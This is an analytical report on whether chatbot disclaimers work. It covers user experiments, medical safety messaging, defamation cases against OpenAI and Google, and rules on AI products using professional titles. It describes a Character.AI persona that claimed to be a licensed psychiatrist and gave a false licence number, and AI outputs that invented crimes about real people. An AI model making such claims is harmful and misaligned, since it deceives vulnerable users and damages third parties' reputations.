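Users cannot tell which answers to check from a notice that appears with every answer. If 1 answer in 50 is wrong, a user who follows the notice checks 50 answers to find one error and, after several weeks of finding almost nothing, has a sensible reason to stop. If a warning appears on only five of the 50 answers, including the wrong one, the user needs to check just those five.

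This also limits what the older chatbot experiments can show about today's products. GPT-4 and GPT-4o no longer represent what chatbots can do. The people in Bo and colleagues' study saw bad advice about half the time, so someone who followed the reminder would soon have found an error. As models become more accurate, users have to check more answers to find each error, and a standing notice becomes easier to ignore.

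In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested expressions of uncertainty placed inside individual answers. They asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions, and most participants also saw answers attributed to an invented AI search engine. These answers actually came from Microsoft's Copilot in July 2023, and half were wrong. For one group, half of the answers began with a first-person phrase such as "I'm not sure, but", and for another, half began with an impersonal phrase such as "It's not clear, but".

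| Condition | Agreed with the AI's answer | Final answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| AI, no expression of uncertainty | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI, "It's not clear, but" | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| AI, "I'm not sure, but" | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

The first-person phrase significantly reduced agreement and raised accuracy, while the impersonal phrase had smaller effects that were not significant. People in the first-person group also reported searching the internet themselves about 34% of the answers marked as uncertain, compared with 23% of the unmarked ones. This is some of the clearest evidence that a warning can get people to check, and the warning appeared at the start of the answer itself.

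Kim and colleagues assigned the cue at random, so it carried no information about which answers were wrong, yet it still worked. A phrase that appeared mainly on wrong answers might work much better. But if the chatbot left it off other wrong answers, users could take its absence as a sign that those were safe, which might do harm. Even the best group with AI did slightly worse than people without it, perhaps because half of the AI's answers were wrong.

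The experiment also shows why self-reports of checking should be treated with caution. Participants said they had based their answer on reading the linked sources in 64% to 72% of cases, depending on the group, but they clicked a link in only 31% to 35%. Some may have counted reading the titles of the links. One participant explained that if a title gave the same answer as the AI, they assumed the answer was right.

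Yu, Chen and colleagues mainly measured intentions rather than behavior in *Effects of a Safety User Interface Bundle on Verification Intentions*. In 2025 they showed 200 Chinese adults aged 60 or over screenshots of a chatbot answering questions about travel and sleep. Half saw only the answers. The others also saw generic source labels and a short panel suggesting that they check authoritative sources and consult professionals where appropriate. Average intention to verify the answers was 4.72 on a seven-point scale among those who saw the labels and panel, compared with 4.41 among those who didn't. Intention to rely on the answers hardly differed between the groups.

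When the researchers offered an expandable panel of source information, 42% of the group with the added cues opened it, compared with 27% of the others. The gap was not significant after adjustment for other differences (*p* = 0.07), and opening a panel takes far less effort than consulting a doctor. Everyone in the group with the added cues saw the labels and the advice together, so the study cannot separate their effects. The labels also did not lead to real sources.

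Other studies in Blanchard and colleagues' review suggest that helping users check answers works better than reminding them to check. Descriptions of where an AI system tends to fail helped users detect errors and rely on the system appropriately in three kinds of task. Source citations reduced reliance on wrong answers, probably because they made checking easier. Explanations without sources increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, and they can make an answer feel complete without making it easier to verify.

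A warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes also does not help users notice errors that arise in their interaction with it. In a study of 1,298 people described in the review, chatbots from 2024 identified a relevant medical condition in 94.9% of cases when tested alone, but members of the public using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. Much of the failure arose in the conversation itself.

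A warning that changes what users do can also make them less willing to use the product. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, "I'm not sure, but" lowered people's desire to use the system from 3.25 to 2.91 on a five-point scale. The warned medical students, by contrast, took ChatGPT's advice as often as students who weren't warned. A company that wants to be able to say it warned its users, whether or not that would help it in court, therefore has a commercial reason to choose the warning that changes their behavior least.

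### The decline of "I am not a doctor"

By 2025, chatbots' medical answers rarely included an explicit warning about the model's own limits. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, asked models released between 2022 and 2025 500 medical questions, three times each. They counted only explicit statements about the model's limits, such as "I am not qualified to give medical advice". The share of answers with such a statement fell from 26.3% for the 2022 model to 12.4% in 2023, 7.5% in 2024 and 0.97% in 2025.

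The 2022 figure comes from a single model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, so part of the change could reflect which companies entered the sample later. But the rate also fell among OpenAI's models, from 26.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 16.5% for GPT-4 and zero for GPT-4.5. Sharma and colleagues report a similar fall for medical images, from 19.6% to 1.05%. The 1.05% figure is hard to reconcile with their own breakdown, in which Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the four 2025 models, added disclaimers to 26–69% of its answers, depending on the type of image.

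Even the early disclaimers were a poor guide to danger. GPT-3.5 Turbo included one in 80.7% of its answers about mental health but in only 0.3% of those about the safety of medicines, where a wrong answer can also do serious harm. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* tested ten invented eye emergencies and found almost no relationship between how often DeepSeek R1's answers carried a disclaimer and how often they were potentially harmful.

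Chatbots seemed far more cautious in a later test. *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues, 2026) reports how four models answered 227 questions from real patients in July 2025. Of the 908 answers, 97% indicated that the user should consult a medical professional. All four models gave stronger advice for more urgent cases.

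The two findings are compatible because Sharma and colleagues excluded advice to see a doctor, which made up most of what Reis and colleagues counted. Both teams tested xAI's Grok 3. It never stated its own limits in the Sharma study, but 89% of its answers in the Reis study told the user to see a professional, in some cases urgently. By 2025, chatbots had largely stopped describing their own limits but were still telling people to see doctors.

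For safety, the referral may be the more useful of the two, because it gives the user something to do and is more urgent for more serious symptoms. But it does not warn the user that the rest of the answer may be wrong. Someone who reads a confident diagnosis followed by "see your GP" could reasonably think that the doctor's job is to treat the condition, not to check the diagnosis.

The figure of about 1% also depends on what people ask. In *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models*, a study of hip X-rays from children with cerebral palsy, GPT-4o gave explicit disclaimers in 96.9% of its answers, while Sharma and colleagues had found rates as low as 1% to 2% for OpenAI's late-2024 models on chest X-rays and skin images. Differences in the prompts may explain much of this gap. Sharma and colleagues reached the models through a programming interface, so they measured the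 text of the answers and not the notices that companies print around a chat window. None of these studies covers the models on sale in late 2026.

Nobody outside the companies knows why the disclaimers disappeared. In the image tests, models that diagnosed more accurately included fewer disclaimers, so developers may have thought them less necessary. Pat Pataranutaporn, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, suspects a commercial motive. He told O'Donnell, in *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren't doctors*, that removing disclaimers makes people worry less and use the product more. He added that leaving users to judge the answers is a way to "free yourself of the obligation to provide the correct advice".

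That last criticism applies at least as well to a company that keeps its disclaimers, since a disclaimer also leaves the user to judge. The warning's location has changed. The statements that disappeared were inside the answers, where Bo and colleagues also put the reminder that seemed to help with logic questions and Kim and colleagues put "I'm not sure, but". The general line that the medical students saw is easier to keep because it can stay on the screen without interrupting any answer.

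## When a disclaimer protects a chatbot's maker

In May 2025 a judge in Georgia dismissed a defamation suit over a false answer from ChatGPT, partly because of OpenAI's warnings. The warnings helped OpenAI mainly because the one person known to have read the answer had seen them and did not believe the answer. A year later a court in Munich rejected the argument that users know AI makes mistakes, and ordered Google to stop publishing false statements in its AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of its search results.

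### Walters v. OpenAI

Mark Walters is an American radio host who campaigns for gun rights. In 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl used ChatGPT to research a lawsuit that the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, had brought against Washington state's attorney general. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C*, Riehl first pasted in parts of the complaint and got an accurate summary. He then gave ChatGPT a link to the document. It replied that it could not use the internet, but after he tried several times it produced a summary in which Walters was accused of embezzling from the foundation. The real lawsuit had nothing to do with embezzlement. Riehl already knew about the case and had a copy of the complaint, and within about an hour and a half he was sure the answer was false.

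Judge Tracie Cason granted summary judgment, which ends a case without a trial when the undisputed facts settle it. She gave three independent reasons:

- **Meaning.** A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as stating "actual facts" about Walters.
- **Fault.** Walters had no evidence that OpenAI was careless. As a public figure he also had to prove "actual malice", meaning that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility, and he could not.
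- **Harm.** Walters admitted under questioning that the answer had not damaged him. He could not get punitive damages either, partly because he had never asked OpenAI for a correction.

Riehl had received unusually good warnings. There was a general notice that ChatGPT "can and does sometimes provide factually inaccurate information", which MLex's *US judge hands win to OpenAI, finding Georgia radio host wasn't defamed* (2025) quotes from the order. ChatGPT had also told him that it could not open the link and that its knowledge stopped at a certain date, which was before the lawsuit. ChatGPT's messages were about the task he had set, so they are more like the "I'm not sure, but" that made people more careful in Kim and colleagues' experiment than like a standing notice.

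In deciding whether OpenAI was at fault, Judge Cason counted the warnings among the precautions it had taken. OpenAI's expert testified that the company led the industry in reducing false output, and Walters did not try to rebut him. Walters argued instead that it was negligent to release a product known to invent things. Cason answered that this would make OpenAI liable for every error no matter how careful it had been, which is strict liability, not negligence. In *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, the law professor Eric Goldman points out a problem with judging a company by industry practice. OpenAI is so prominent that it more or less sets the standard it has to meet, and a smaller company might fail to meet that standard.

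It is hard to tell how much the disclaimers alone achieved, since Walters would have lost on the question of harm even without them. Goldman observes that if disclaimers were enough to defeat such claims, bringing one would be pointless, but the ruling does not hold that they are enough. Nataly Tedone, a reputation lawyer writing for Inforrm, thinks the same claim would also struggle in England, though for a different reason: English law requires serious harm to reputation, and a statement does little harm when its only reader disbelieves it.

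### Why Munich treated the summary as Google's own statement

In January 2026, when people typed the name of the Munich publisher Verlagshaus24 into Google, autocomplete suggested the German word for "scam". Those who accepted the suggestion could get an AI Overview that began with "Yes" and described subscription traps, demands for bills already paid and frequent name changes. One version also named the publisher's subsidiary, GeraMond. The main source cited, a law firm's warning about a different business, mentioned neither publisher.

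The publishers' lawyers complained to Google on February 2. A search eight days later still produced similar text, and on February 24 Google asked for more information. The overviews later changed, and some included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious firm. Google argued that these changes made a court order unnecessary.

On May 28, 2026, Munich Regional Court I (2026) granted most of what the publishers wanted in case 26 O 869/26. Its preliminary injunction forbids Google to repeat the statements, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation, but awards no damages. Digital Policy Alert's *Germany* (2026) lists the injunction as in force from that day. In early July Google was planning to appeal, according to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026), so a higher court may still rule differently.

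German law treats someone who directly infringes another's rights more strictly than someone who only contributes to the infringement. Search engines usually count as contributors. Under a 2018 decision of Germany's Federal Court of Justice, they need to act only once someone has alerted them to an obvious violation. Google asked for the same treatment, saying it merely displayed information from other websites.

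The Munich judges disagreed because the overview did more than list what others had written. It answered the query with a "Yes", arranged the material under its own headings and added advice. Most importantly, it contained claims that appeared on none of the linked pages, including one that connected the publishers to the suspect firms. The judges attributed the result to Google because Google had introduced the system and controlled its algorithms.

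They also thought that the reasons for protecting search engines did not apply to Google's summaries. A search engine cannot investigate the truth of every page it lists, but Google can compare its own summary with the pages underneath it. Summaries are convenient but, unlike links, are not needed to make the internet usable. And if Google had to act only on obvious violations, the publishers could be left without a remedy, since the linked websites had not made the disputed statements. This last argument is the hardest for Google to answer. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks*, considers the falsehood ordinary and the theory of liability new.

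### "Users know that AI makes mistakes"

At the hearing, Google's lawyers argued that users can check the links and know they must, because nobody should trust AI blindly. The judges accepted that this might be true but rejected it as a defence, because a speaker is normally liable for a false statement even if the audience could disprove it with more research. German courts already apply this rule to newspaper headlines that make sense on their own, since many people read only the front page. The overview also made sense on its own and gave no hint that it might be unreliable. Google's further explanations were in a box that opened only when the user clicked on three dots. The FTC takes the similar view that fine print cannot reverse a headline.

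The judges added that the feature would be much less useful if everyone knew it was unreliable and checked all the links each time. Suppose the overview takes one minute to read and the linked pages take ten. A user who trusts the overview saves nine minutes, while a user who also reads the pages, as Google's lawyers described, spends eleven. The overview saves time only for users who don't check the links, which makes it awkward for Google to argue in its defense that users check them.

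The point is slightly overstated. A summary can help people choose which link to open, and they can check only the claims that matter to them. But readers have little reason to check an accusation of fraud. Someone considering a magazine subscription can buy from another publisher instead, so they lose almost nothing by believing a false accusation, while the accused publisher loses the sale.

Before Google tried to attribute the words to other websites, Air Canada argued that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. According to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026), Jake Moffatt consulted the airline's chatbot after his grandmother died, and it told him he could buy a full-fare ticket and claim a bereavement discount within 90 days. Air Canada had no such policy and refused to pay. In February 2024 Christopher Rivers of the British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal called the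 idea that the chatbot was a separate legal entity "a remarkable submission" and ordered the airline to pay.

If a chatbot alone were responsible for its mistakes, the customer would bear the whole loss, because a chatbot has no money and no legal personality. The same argument would be strange if a company made it about any other part of its business. An airline that printed the wrong policy in a brochure could not claim that the brochure was responsible.

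### Starbuck v. Google

An American court will probably have to decide how much legal protection Google's warnings give it. Robert Starbuck, a filmmaker and activist, is suing the company over 22 outputs its AI products produced between August and October 2025. They included claims that several women had accused him of sexual assault, that he was involved in the January 6 riot at the US Capitol, and that he had shot a man in the leg. Google does not contend that any of these claims are true.

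Google cited its disclaimers when it asked the Delaware Superior Court to dismiss *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026). It argued that no reasonable person could have relied on its AI's outputs after seeing the warnings, and that a company that warns people about errors is not acting with actual malice. Judge Adams refused to dismiss the case on July 24, 2026.

Judge Adams put off deciding whether the disclaimers work until after discovery, the stage when the two sides exchange evidence. Starbuck had not mentioned the disclaimers in his complaint and Google had not supplied them as an exhibit, so the court could not tell "what disclaimer was presented to whom". It would need to know the wording, how prominent the notice was when the outputs appeared, and whether people looking up Starbuck saw it. In *Walters* the judge had that evidence before she ruled.

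Even with such evidence, *Walters* may help Google less than it hopes. Under Delaware law, Starbuck does not have to prove that readers believed the statements, though he alleges that one person who approached him believed he had been at the riot. He also says he had complained to Google repeatedly. He first complained in public posts in 2023 and 2024 about an older chatbot, Bard, and then, he says, in two letters to Google's legal department shortly before the 22 outputs. He accuses Google of deliberately designing its AI to defame him. Google cited no case on how a disclaimer affects a claim of intentional falsehood.

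Starbuck's accusation of deliberate design and his figure of 2,843,917 users who received false statements about him both rest on an "admission" by Google's own AI. Google objected that he calls the AI a liar everywhere else but wants the court to believe it here. Judge Adams let both allegations stand because at this stage a Delaware plaintiff needs to show only that success is possible. A chatbot's account of its own design is poor evidence, so these parts of the case may fail later.

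Surviving a motion to dismiss is also weak evidence that a plaintiff will win. Walters got past the same stage in January 2024, according to a filing in Gwinnett County Superior Court (2025), and lost 16 months later.

### What decides whether the notice helps

| | Walters v. OpenAI | Publishers v. Google, Munich | Starbuck v. Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known readers | One journalist | People searching for the publishers | Two people, and allegedly many more |
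| Warning | The reader saw several | None in the text of the overview | Not yet established |
| Had the company received a complaint? | No | Yes | Yes, according to Starbuck |
| Fault required | Negligence, and actual malice for a public figure | None | Actual malice |
| Remedy sought | Damages | An order to stop | Damages |
| Result | OpenAI won | The publishers mostly won, provisionally | The case continues |

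None of these claimants was suing as a user bound by the company's terms, so a disclaimer helps the company only by changing what readers believe or by showing that the company took care. Suppose a chatbot falsely tells 1,000 people that someone committed theft, and the disclaimer leads 900 of them to disregard the accusation. The disclaimer does not protect the victim's reputation among the 100 who still believe it. In *Walters*, the only reader did not believe the accusation.

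The figure of 900 is also generous, because the notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes had no detectable effect on how often medical students took its advice. A judge who infers that readers were sceptical merely because a notice was on the screen therefore has only weak support from experiments. Judge Cason did not need that inference, because Riehl had admitted that he knew the answer was false.

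Third parties are particularly vulnerable to chatbot errors because they may not learn of an error until it has spread. UTS describes a Sydney newspaper illustrator who drew a picture for a story about a historical child murder. Google's AI summaries took the illustrator's name from the credit and identified them as the alleged murderer. Google quickly corrected the error, but no warning to users could have helped the illustrator avoid it.

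Courts also differ on whose reading counts. Cason considered a reasonable reader in Riehl's position, with his knowledge and experience. The Munich court considered an ordinary reader, so one expert's scepticism would not have helped Google much. Tedone expects companies to find it harder to rely on the ordinary reader, because the more people trust AI, the less plausible it is that they read its answers as guesses, despite any disclaimer.

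More accurate products could make disclaimers weaker in court. *Google Found Responsible for AI-Generated Search Results* cites an analysis that found inaccuracies in roughly 10% of AI Overviews. If nine out of ten are right, it is fairly reasonable for a reader to believe any one of them. If 99 out of 100 were right, Google would face fewer complaints but would find it harder to argue in any of them that the reader should have known better.

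How confident the output sounds matters for the same reason. Riehl got a reply from ChatGPT that it could not open the document before he got its purported summary, which should make anyone suspicious. Google's overview, by contrast, began with an unqualified "Yes". A general warning is less effective when the answer it accompanies sounds confident, and in the Munich case the text contained no warning.

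A company's advertising has so far mattered less than one might expect. Walters argued that OpenAI acted with malice because it marketed ChatGPT as a research tool while knowing it could invent things. He lost, and that result makes sense on malice, which depends on what a company knew about a statement, not on how it promoted the product. Marketing is more relevant to what readers expect. The name "Autopilot" counted in the Miami case because it helped show what an ordinary consumer would expect of the car. A claimant could use a chatbot's advertising in the same way if an ordinary reader, rather than Riehl, had read the false statement.

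The type of claim probably explains more of the split than any view about AI. Walters wanted damages and had to prove fault, so OpenAI's precautions, including its warnings, were relevant. The publishers wanted an order making Google stop. The judges note in the official German text, LG München I (2026), that such an order does not depend on fault, so it did not matter how carefully Google had designed the feature or warned its users. Obeying the order also costs Google far less than paying damages for every reader would. The Munich ruling does not show that a German court would award damages on the same facts.

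The publishers' complaints also mattered. The Munich judges were willing to consider that Google might have to check an overview only after someone had objected to it, but the publishers had objected twice, by email and through Google's own form. A general notice to readers that some answer may be wrong is a poor response once someone has told the company which one. Starbuck's letters could matter for the same reason, although their contents are not yet public and he will have to prove that the right people at Google knew about them.

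### Notices and terms of use

Companies often put notices that inform users and terms that limit their claims in the same document. Microsoft (2025) does so in its terms for the consumer version of Copilot, its chatbot, which took effect on October 24, 2025:

| What Microsoft writes | What it does | Whom it can affect |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot can make mistakes, so check before acting | Informs | Users who read it |
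| Microsoft gives no warranty of any kind | Excludes claims | Users, whether or not they read it |
| Users are "solely responsible" for Actions, the tasks Copilot carries out for them | Assigns responsibility | Users, and only indirectly the people they deal with |
| Users will cover Microsoft's losses from claims related to their use | Moves the cost of other people's claims | Users |
| US disputes go to arbitration, with no class actions | Restricts how users can sue | Users in the United States |

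A warning buried in terms of use is a bad notice, because a notice works only if someone reads and understands it. The warning may still be part of a valid contract, since Microsoft treats anyone who uses Copilot as having agreed to the terms. A clear line under the chat box informs people well, but a person who knows that a chatbot can be wrong has not given up the right to sue over its mistakes.

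A disclaimer in a chatbot's terms of use can serve both as a contract term and as evidence. In *Walters*, OpenAI's terms of use were among the disclaimers that Cason considered, even though Walters was not suing as a user and the terms could not bind him as a contract. They counted as evidence of what OpenAI had told Riehl and of the care it had taken.

The user's promise to cover Microsoft's losses is the broadest term. Suppose a court ordered Microsoft to pay $100,000 to someone whom Copilot had defamed. The victim never agreed to Microsoft's terms and can collect the money. But the wording of those terms would let Microsoft seek the $100,000 and its legal fees from the user whose question produced the statement, even though the user cannot inspect or repair Copilot. Microsoft would rarely find it worthwhile to pursue an individual for such a sum, and a court might well refuse to enforce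 the term against a consumer.

Each country's law limits what terms like these can do. The European Union does not let a maker exclude liability for a defective product by contract. Microsoft (2026) lists wording added for Brazilian consumer law, effective September 30, 2026, in its summary of changes to the general services agreement that also covers Copilot. The same warning may therefore give a company quite different legal protection in different countries.

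### "For entertainment purposes only"

In April 2026 several news sites reported that Microsoft had written in its Copilot terms that "Copilot is for entertainment purposes only" and had told users not to rely on it for important advice. Android Authority's *Microsoft put the same disclaimer on Copilot that a psychic uses* (2026) contrasted this with Microsoft's heavy promotion of Copilot for business.

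The contrast is smaller than it looks because Microsoft's terms do not apply to Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version built into its office software, unless that product itself refers to them. The conflict within the consumer product is more revealing. Microsoft opens the terms by welcoming users to "your personal AI companion" and later sets rules for shopping through Copilot and having it carry out tasks, which few people would call entertainment.

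The phrase states what Copilot is for and, unlike "it can make mistakes", gives users no information about how it fails. Microsoft could use it to argue that anyone who took medical or financial advice from Copilot had misused the product. That argument would be weak if the company had encouraged such uses elsewhere. An injured user could also cite the phrase as evidence that Microsoft knew Copilot was unfit for advice and offered it anyway.

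A Microsoft spokesperson called the wording "legacy language" from when Copilot was a search companion in Bing, and promised to change it in the next update, ITPro reported. The sentence was still on Microsoft's website on April 10, according to Windows Latest (2026).

The explanation is plausible but incomplete. Microsoft had revised the terms only six months earlier, and it described them as rewritten and reorganised to be clearer, with new rules for tasks and shopping. Either nobody noticed the old sentence or somebody decided to keep it. The reply has made the sentence much less useful to Microsoft in court. If Microsoft claimed that Copilot was only for fun, a user's lawyer could quote the spokesperson's concession that the sentence was "no longer reflective of how Copilot is used today".

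## AI products named after professions

Users can infer little about quality from names like "Copilot" and "companion". A professional title is much more specific. Someone who hires a human lawyer, doctor or therapist can expect training, a licence, a legal duty of care, and a licensing body that will hear complaints about bad work and can revoke the licence. A chatbot can carry the same title without any of these, though it may still give good advice.

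A false title can mislead people about responsibility as well as performance. A driver who overestimates "Autopilot" is wrong about what the car can do, while a user who thinks a chatbot is a licensed psychiatrist is also wrong about who will answer for a mistake. Regulators can challenge such a title under advertising law by arguing that the product does not perform as the title implies, or under licensing law by arguing that nobody behind the product holds the licence, however good the advice is.

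### The "robot lawyer"

DoNotPay, an online subscription service, advertised itself as "the world's first robot lawyer", able to sue anyone at the press of a button. It charged $36 every two months for services that included demand letters, small-claims lawsuits and divorce settlements, according to the FTC's *Complaint* of January 2025. Its website prominently displayed a quotation that compared the service favourably with human lawyers and was credited to the *Los Angeles Times*, but came from a high-school student's opinion piece on the newspaper's site for young contributors.

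The FTC alleged that DoNotPay had never tested whether the service worked like a human lawyer, that its employees had not checked the quality of most of the legal documents, and that it had not hired or retained any lawyers to do so. In the feature for people suing over an assault, the chatbot asked for a short phrase describing the incident and then for any other questions or concerns, to which it always gave the same irrelevant reply. It then produced a half-page letter containing the phrase, a demand for money and a warning that a court judgment could be costly.

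DoNotPay was slow to stop using the title "robot lawyer". The State Bar of California, which regulates the state's lawyers, began investigating in November 2021, and two months later the company's chief executive promised to stop using the phrase. In June 2023 the company told the Bar that it had removed the phrase from its website and social media, but the FTC still found it in two app stores that November.

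The Bar alleged that DoNotPay was practising law without a licence, while the FTC alleged that it did not do what a lawyer does. These complaints are nearly opposite, but both can be right, because a badly drafted legal letter is still legal work. Improving the product would address only the FTC's complaint and might make the Bar more concerned.

DoNotPay settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC's *Decision and Order* required it to pay $193,000 and notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023. The company may not claim that a product works like a human lawyer unless it has competent and reliable evidence, such as objective tests by qualified people using methods that the profession accepts. The same restriction applies to claims about other professional services, including medicine, psychology and accounting. These limits last for at least 20 years.

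The FTC's order would still let a company call its system a "lawyer" if the company could prove that the system did a lawyer's work well. The system would not need a licence, and its customers would have no professional body to complain to.

At the subscription price the FTC gives, about 890 subscribers would pay $193,000 in a year. The FTC may use the money for refunds, but a refund does not cover a customer's losses from relying on a bad document. Someone who lost a $5,000 claim because of a useless letter might get back $216 for a year's subscription, whereas the client of a negligent human lawyer could sue for the lost claim. Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner, wrote that customers had probably relied on inadequate contracts and filings, and that the consequences could be "ruinous". He also stressed that the agency was holding an AI company to the same standard of honesty as any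 other business.

### Health-care titles in California and Illinois

California already prohibited people from claiming to be doctors or nurses without a licence. But those rules explicitly covered only individuals and corporations, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 489 (Bonta)* (2025). Assembly Bill 489, which the governor signed in October 2025, extends them to AI.

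*Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025), as published by LegiScan, contains two main rules. First, if an existing law reserves a term for licensed health professionals, the state can enforce that law against anyone who develops or deploys an AI system that uses the term. Second, an AI product may not use wording that implies a licensed human is providing its advice or care. A chatbot presented as "Dr Lee, licensed psychologist" would probably break both rules. One presented as an "AI doctor" might comply with the second, since it isn't presented as human, but could still break the first. Whether a looser word such as "therapist" is prohibited by itself depends on the existing laws for each profession.

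Both rules cover a product's "functionality" as well as its advertising, so a company cannot comply just by choosing a modest name if its chatbot claims in conversation to be a nurse.

The licensing board for each profession enforces AB 489 and can ask a court for an injunction. The law sets no fine of its own and relies on existing remedies, which include criminal penalties for misusing some titles. Each use of a prohibited term is a separate violation, so a chatbot that used such a term in 1,000 conversations would commit at least 1,000 violations. In December 2025 the Medical Board of California was planning to report the change in its newsletter and help create an enforcement code, according to its *Legislative Analysis* (2025).

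Illinois regulates the activity of therapy as well as the way companies describe it. Under Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0054*, passed in 2025, nobody may provide, advertise or offer therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Even a licensed therapist may not let AI do any of the following:

- make therapeutic decisions independently
- communicate with clients therapeutically
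- produce recommendations or treatment plans that the therapist has not reviewed and approved
- detect emotions or mental states

The therapist may use AI for tasks such as scheduling, billing and keeping notes. If the AI works from recorded sessions, the client must consent in writing, and accepting general terms of use does not count as consent. The state's Department of Financial and Professional Regulation investigates violations and, after a hearing, can impose a penalty of up to $10,000 for each, based partly on the harm caused.

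The Illinois law also leaves a therapist who uses AI with "full responsibility" for everything the AI produces, so the client still has a licensed person to complain to. The therapist could become a moral crumple zone if the tool makes errors that are hard to spot, although a therapist, unlike a driver, has time to check its work.

Names still matter under the Illinois law because it exempts self-help materials that do not "purport to offer therapy". A company might rename its "AI therapist" a "wellness guide" and argue that the chatbot is self-help material. The argument might fail, because the law's definition of therapy covers any service provided to improve someone's mental health. Separate medical device rules may also apply, depending on the use the maker declares.

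### "You are her patient"

Users, rather than the company, choose most of the titles on Character.AI, a site for conversations with invented characters. They have created more than 18 million characters, which other users can search for. The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) describes what a state investigator found when he searched for "psychiatry".

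One of the many results was "Emilie", whose description read, "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." The investigator wrote that he felt sad, empty and tired all the time. The chatbot mentioned depression and asked whether he wanted to book an assessment. When he asked if it could judge whether medication might help, it replied that this was "within my remit as a Doctor". It also claimed to have attended medical school in London and practised for seven years. When he asked if it was licensed in Pennsylvania, it said yes and gave an invalid licence number. Users had interacted with the character about 45,500 times by mid-April 2026.

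Pennsylvania sued Character Technologies, the owner of Character.AI, on May 1, 2026. The company declined to discuss the suit but pointed to its notices to users (Levy, 2026, *Pennsylvania sues Character.AI after its chatbot allegedly told a state investigator*). The notices state that characters are not real people, that everything they say "should be treated as fiction" and that nobody should rely on them for professional advice.

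This defence is stronger than it may sound. "You are her patient" reads like the start of a role-play, and an actor who plays a doctor is not practising medicine. Many of the 45,500 interactions may have been with people who wanted a story. But the investigator asked exactly what a careful patient would ask, and the answer contradicted the notice. Unlike the phrase in the answer that made people more careful in Kim and colleagues' experiment, this answer gave users a reason to be less careful.

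The user who made the character is also hard to blame. The law firm Dechert notes that a user created "Emilie". That user presumably wrote the description, but Character.AI's model generated the conversation, probably including the false licence number.

Pennsylvania sued under its existing Medical Practice Act, as Brown points out in *No AI Law, No Problem*. The act lets the state ask a court to stop unlicensed practice without showing that anyone was harmed. The notices may therefore help the company less than OpenAI's notices helped it in *Walters*, where harm mattered. But the act forbids a "person" from practising medicine without a licence, so the state must persuade the court that a company does this when its software poses as a doctor. California's AB 489 avoids this problem by naming developers and deployers.

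### What has come of the complaints

Kentucky sued Character Technologies and its founders in January 2026, mainly over child safety. The state alleged, among other things, that characters labelled "psychologists", "therapists" and "doctors" gave minors mental health advice. It is seeking $2,000 for each wilful violation, according to Bot Mutiny's *Kentucky Sues Character.AI and Its Founders Over Child Safety, Complaint Shows* (2026). Bot Mutiny found no ruling on the allegations in the material it reviewed.

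Meta's AI Studio, which also lets users create and share characters, has faced similar complaints. In June 2025 the Consumer Federation of America and other groups asked the FTC and state attorneys general to investigate "therapist" characters on both platforms. That August the Texas attorney general announced an investigation of both companies.

On October 12, 2026, Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. Two days later, 40 attorneys general filed a notice in the bankruptcy court. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) mentions characters that present themselves as psychologists, therapists and doctors, and private conversations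 about mental health that the company collected through its chatbots. The states worried that a buyer could reverse the company's voluntary limits on children's access.

The attorneys general set nine conditions for anyone who acquired the platform and its users' data. Rijo (2026) found in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* that the November draft contract for buyers included none of them. The court could still impose conditions when approving a sale. In early December the company selected a buyer, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, which bid more than $32 million and plans to keep the platform running. Disney is to pay $20 million for certain legal claims and a licence to some of the technology. The court's hearing on both deals is scheduled for December 7 and 8, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*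 (2026).

The bankruptcy limits what the states can gain from winning. At Kentucky's rate of $2,000, 26,000 violations would use up the $52 million from the two sales, and other creditors also have claims on that money. An order against Character Technologies might also achieve little if another company runs the platform and is not bound by the order.

### Does removing the title help?

A chatbot can give the same advice without a professional title in its name. ChatGPT has no such title to remove, but Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports on a man who says it gave him dangerous medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance. He alleges that the advice led him to delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in an artery of the lungs.

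The laws differ in how much of this problem they cover:

| Situation | FTC's rule on deception | California's AB 489 | Illinois therapy law |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company sells an untested "AI psychologist" | Covered if buyers would expect a psychologist's standard of work | Probably covered, because of the title | Covered if the company offers therapy |
| A chatbot with an ordinary name claims a medical licence in conversation | Probably covered, as a false claim | Covered | Covered if it is offering therapy |
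| A chatbot with no title gives a distressed user bad advice | Usually not covered, unless the advertising misled | Not covered | Possibly covered, depending on what counts as therapy |

Supporters of title rules reply that people trust the advice because of the title. The California Assembly committee described the state's rules as protection against people who exploit "a trusted title". This is a legislator's argument rather than an experimental result, but the IIHS survey of driver-assistance names gives it some indirect support, since "Doctor", like "Autopilot", describes a job that the user can leave to someone else.

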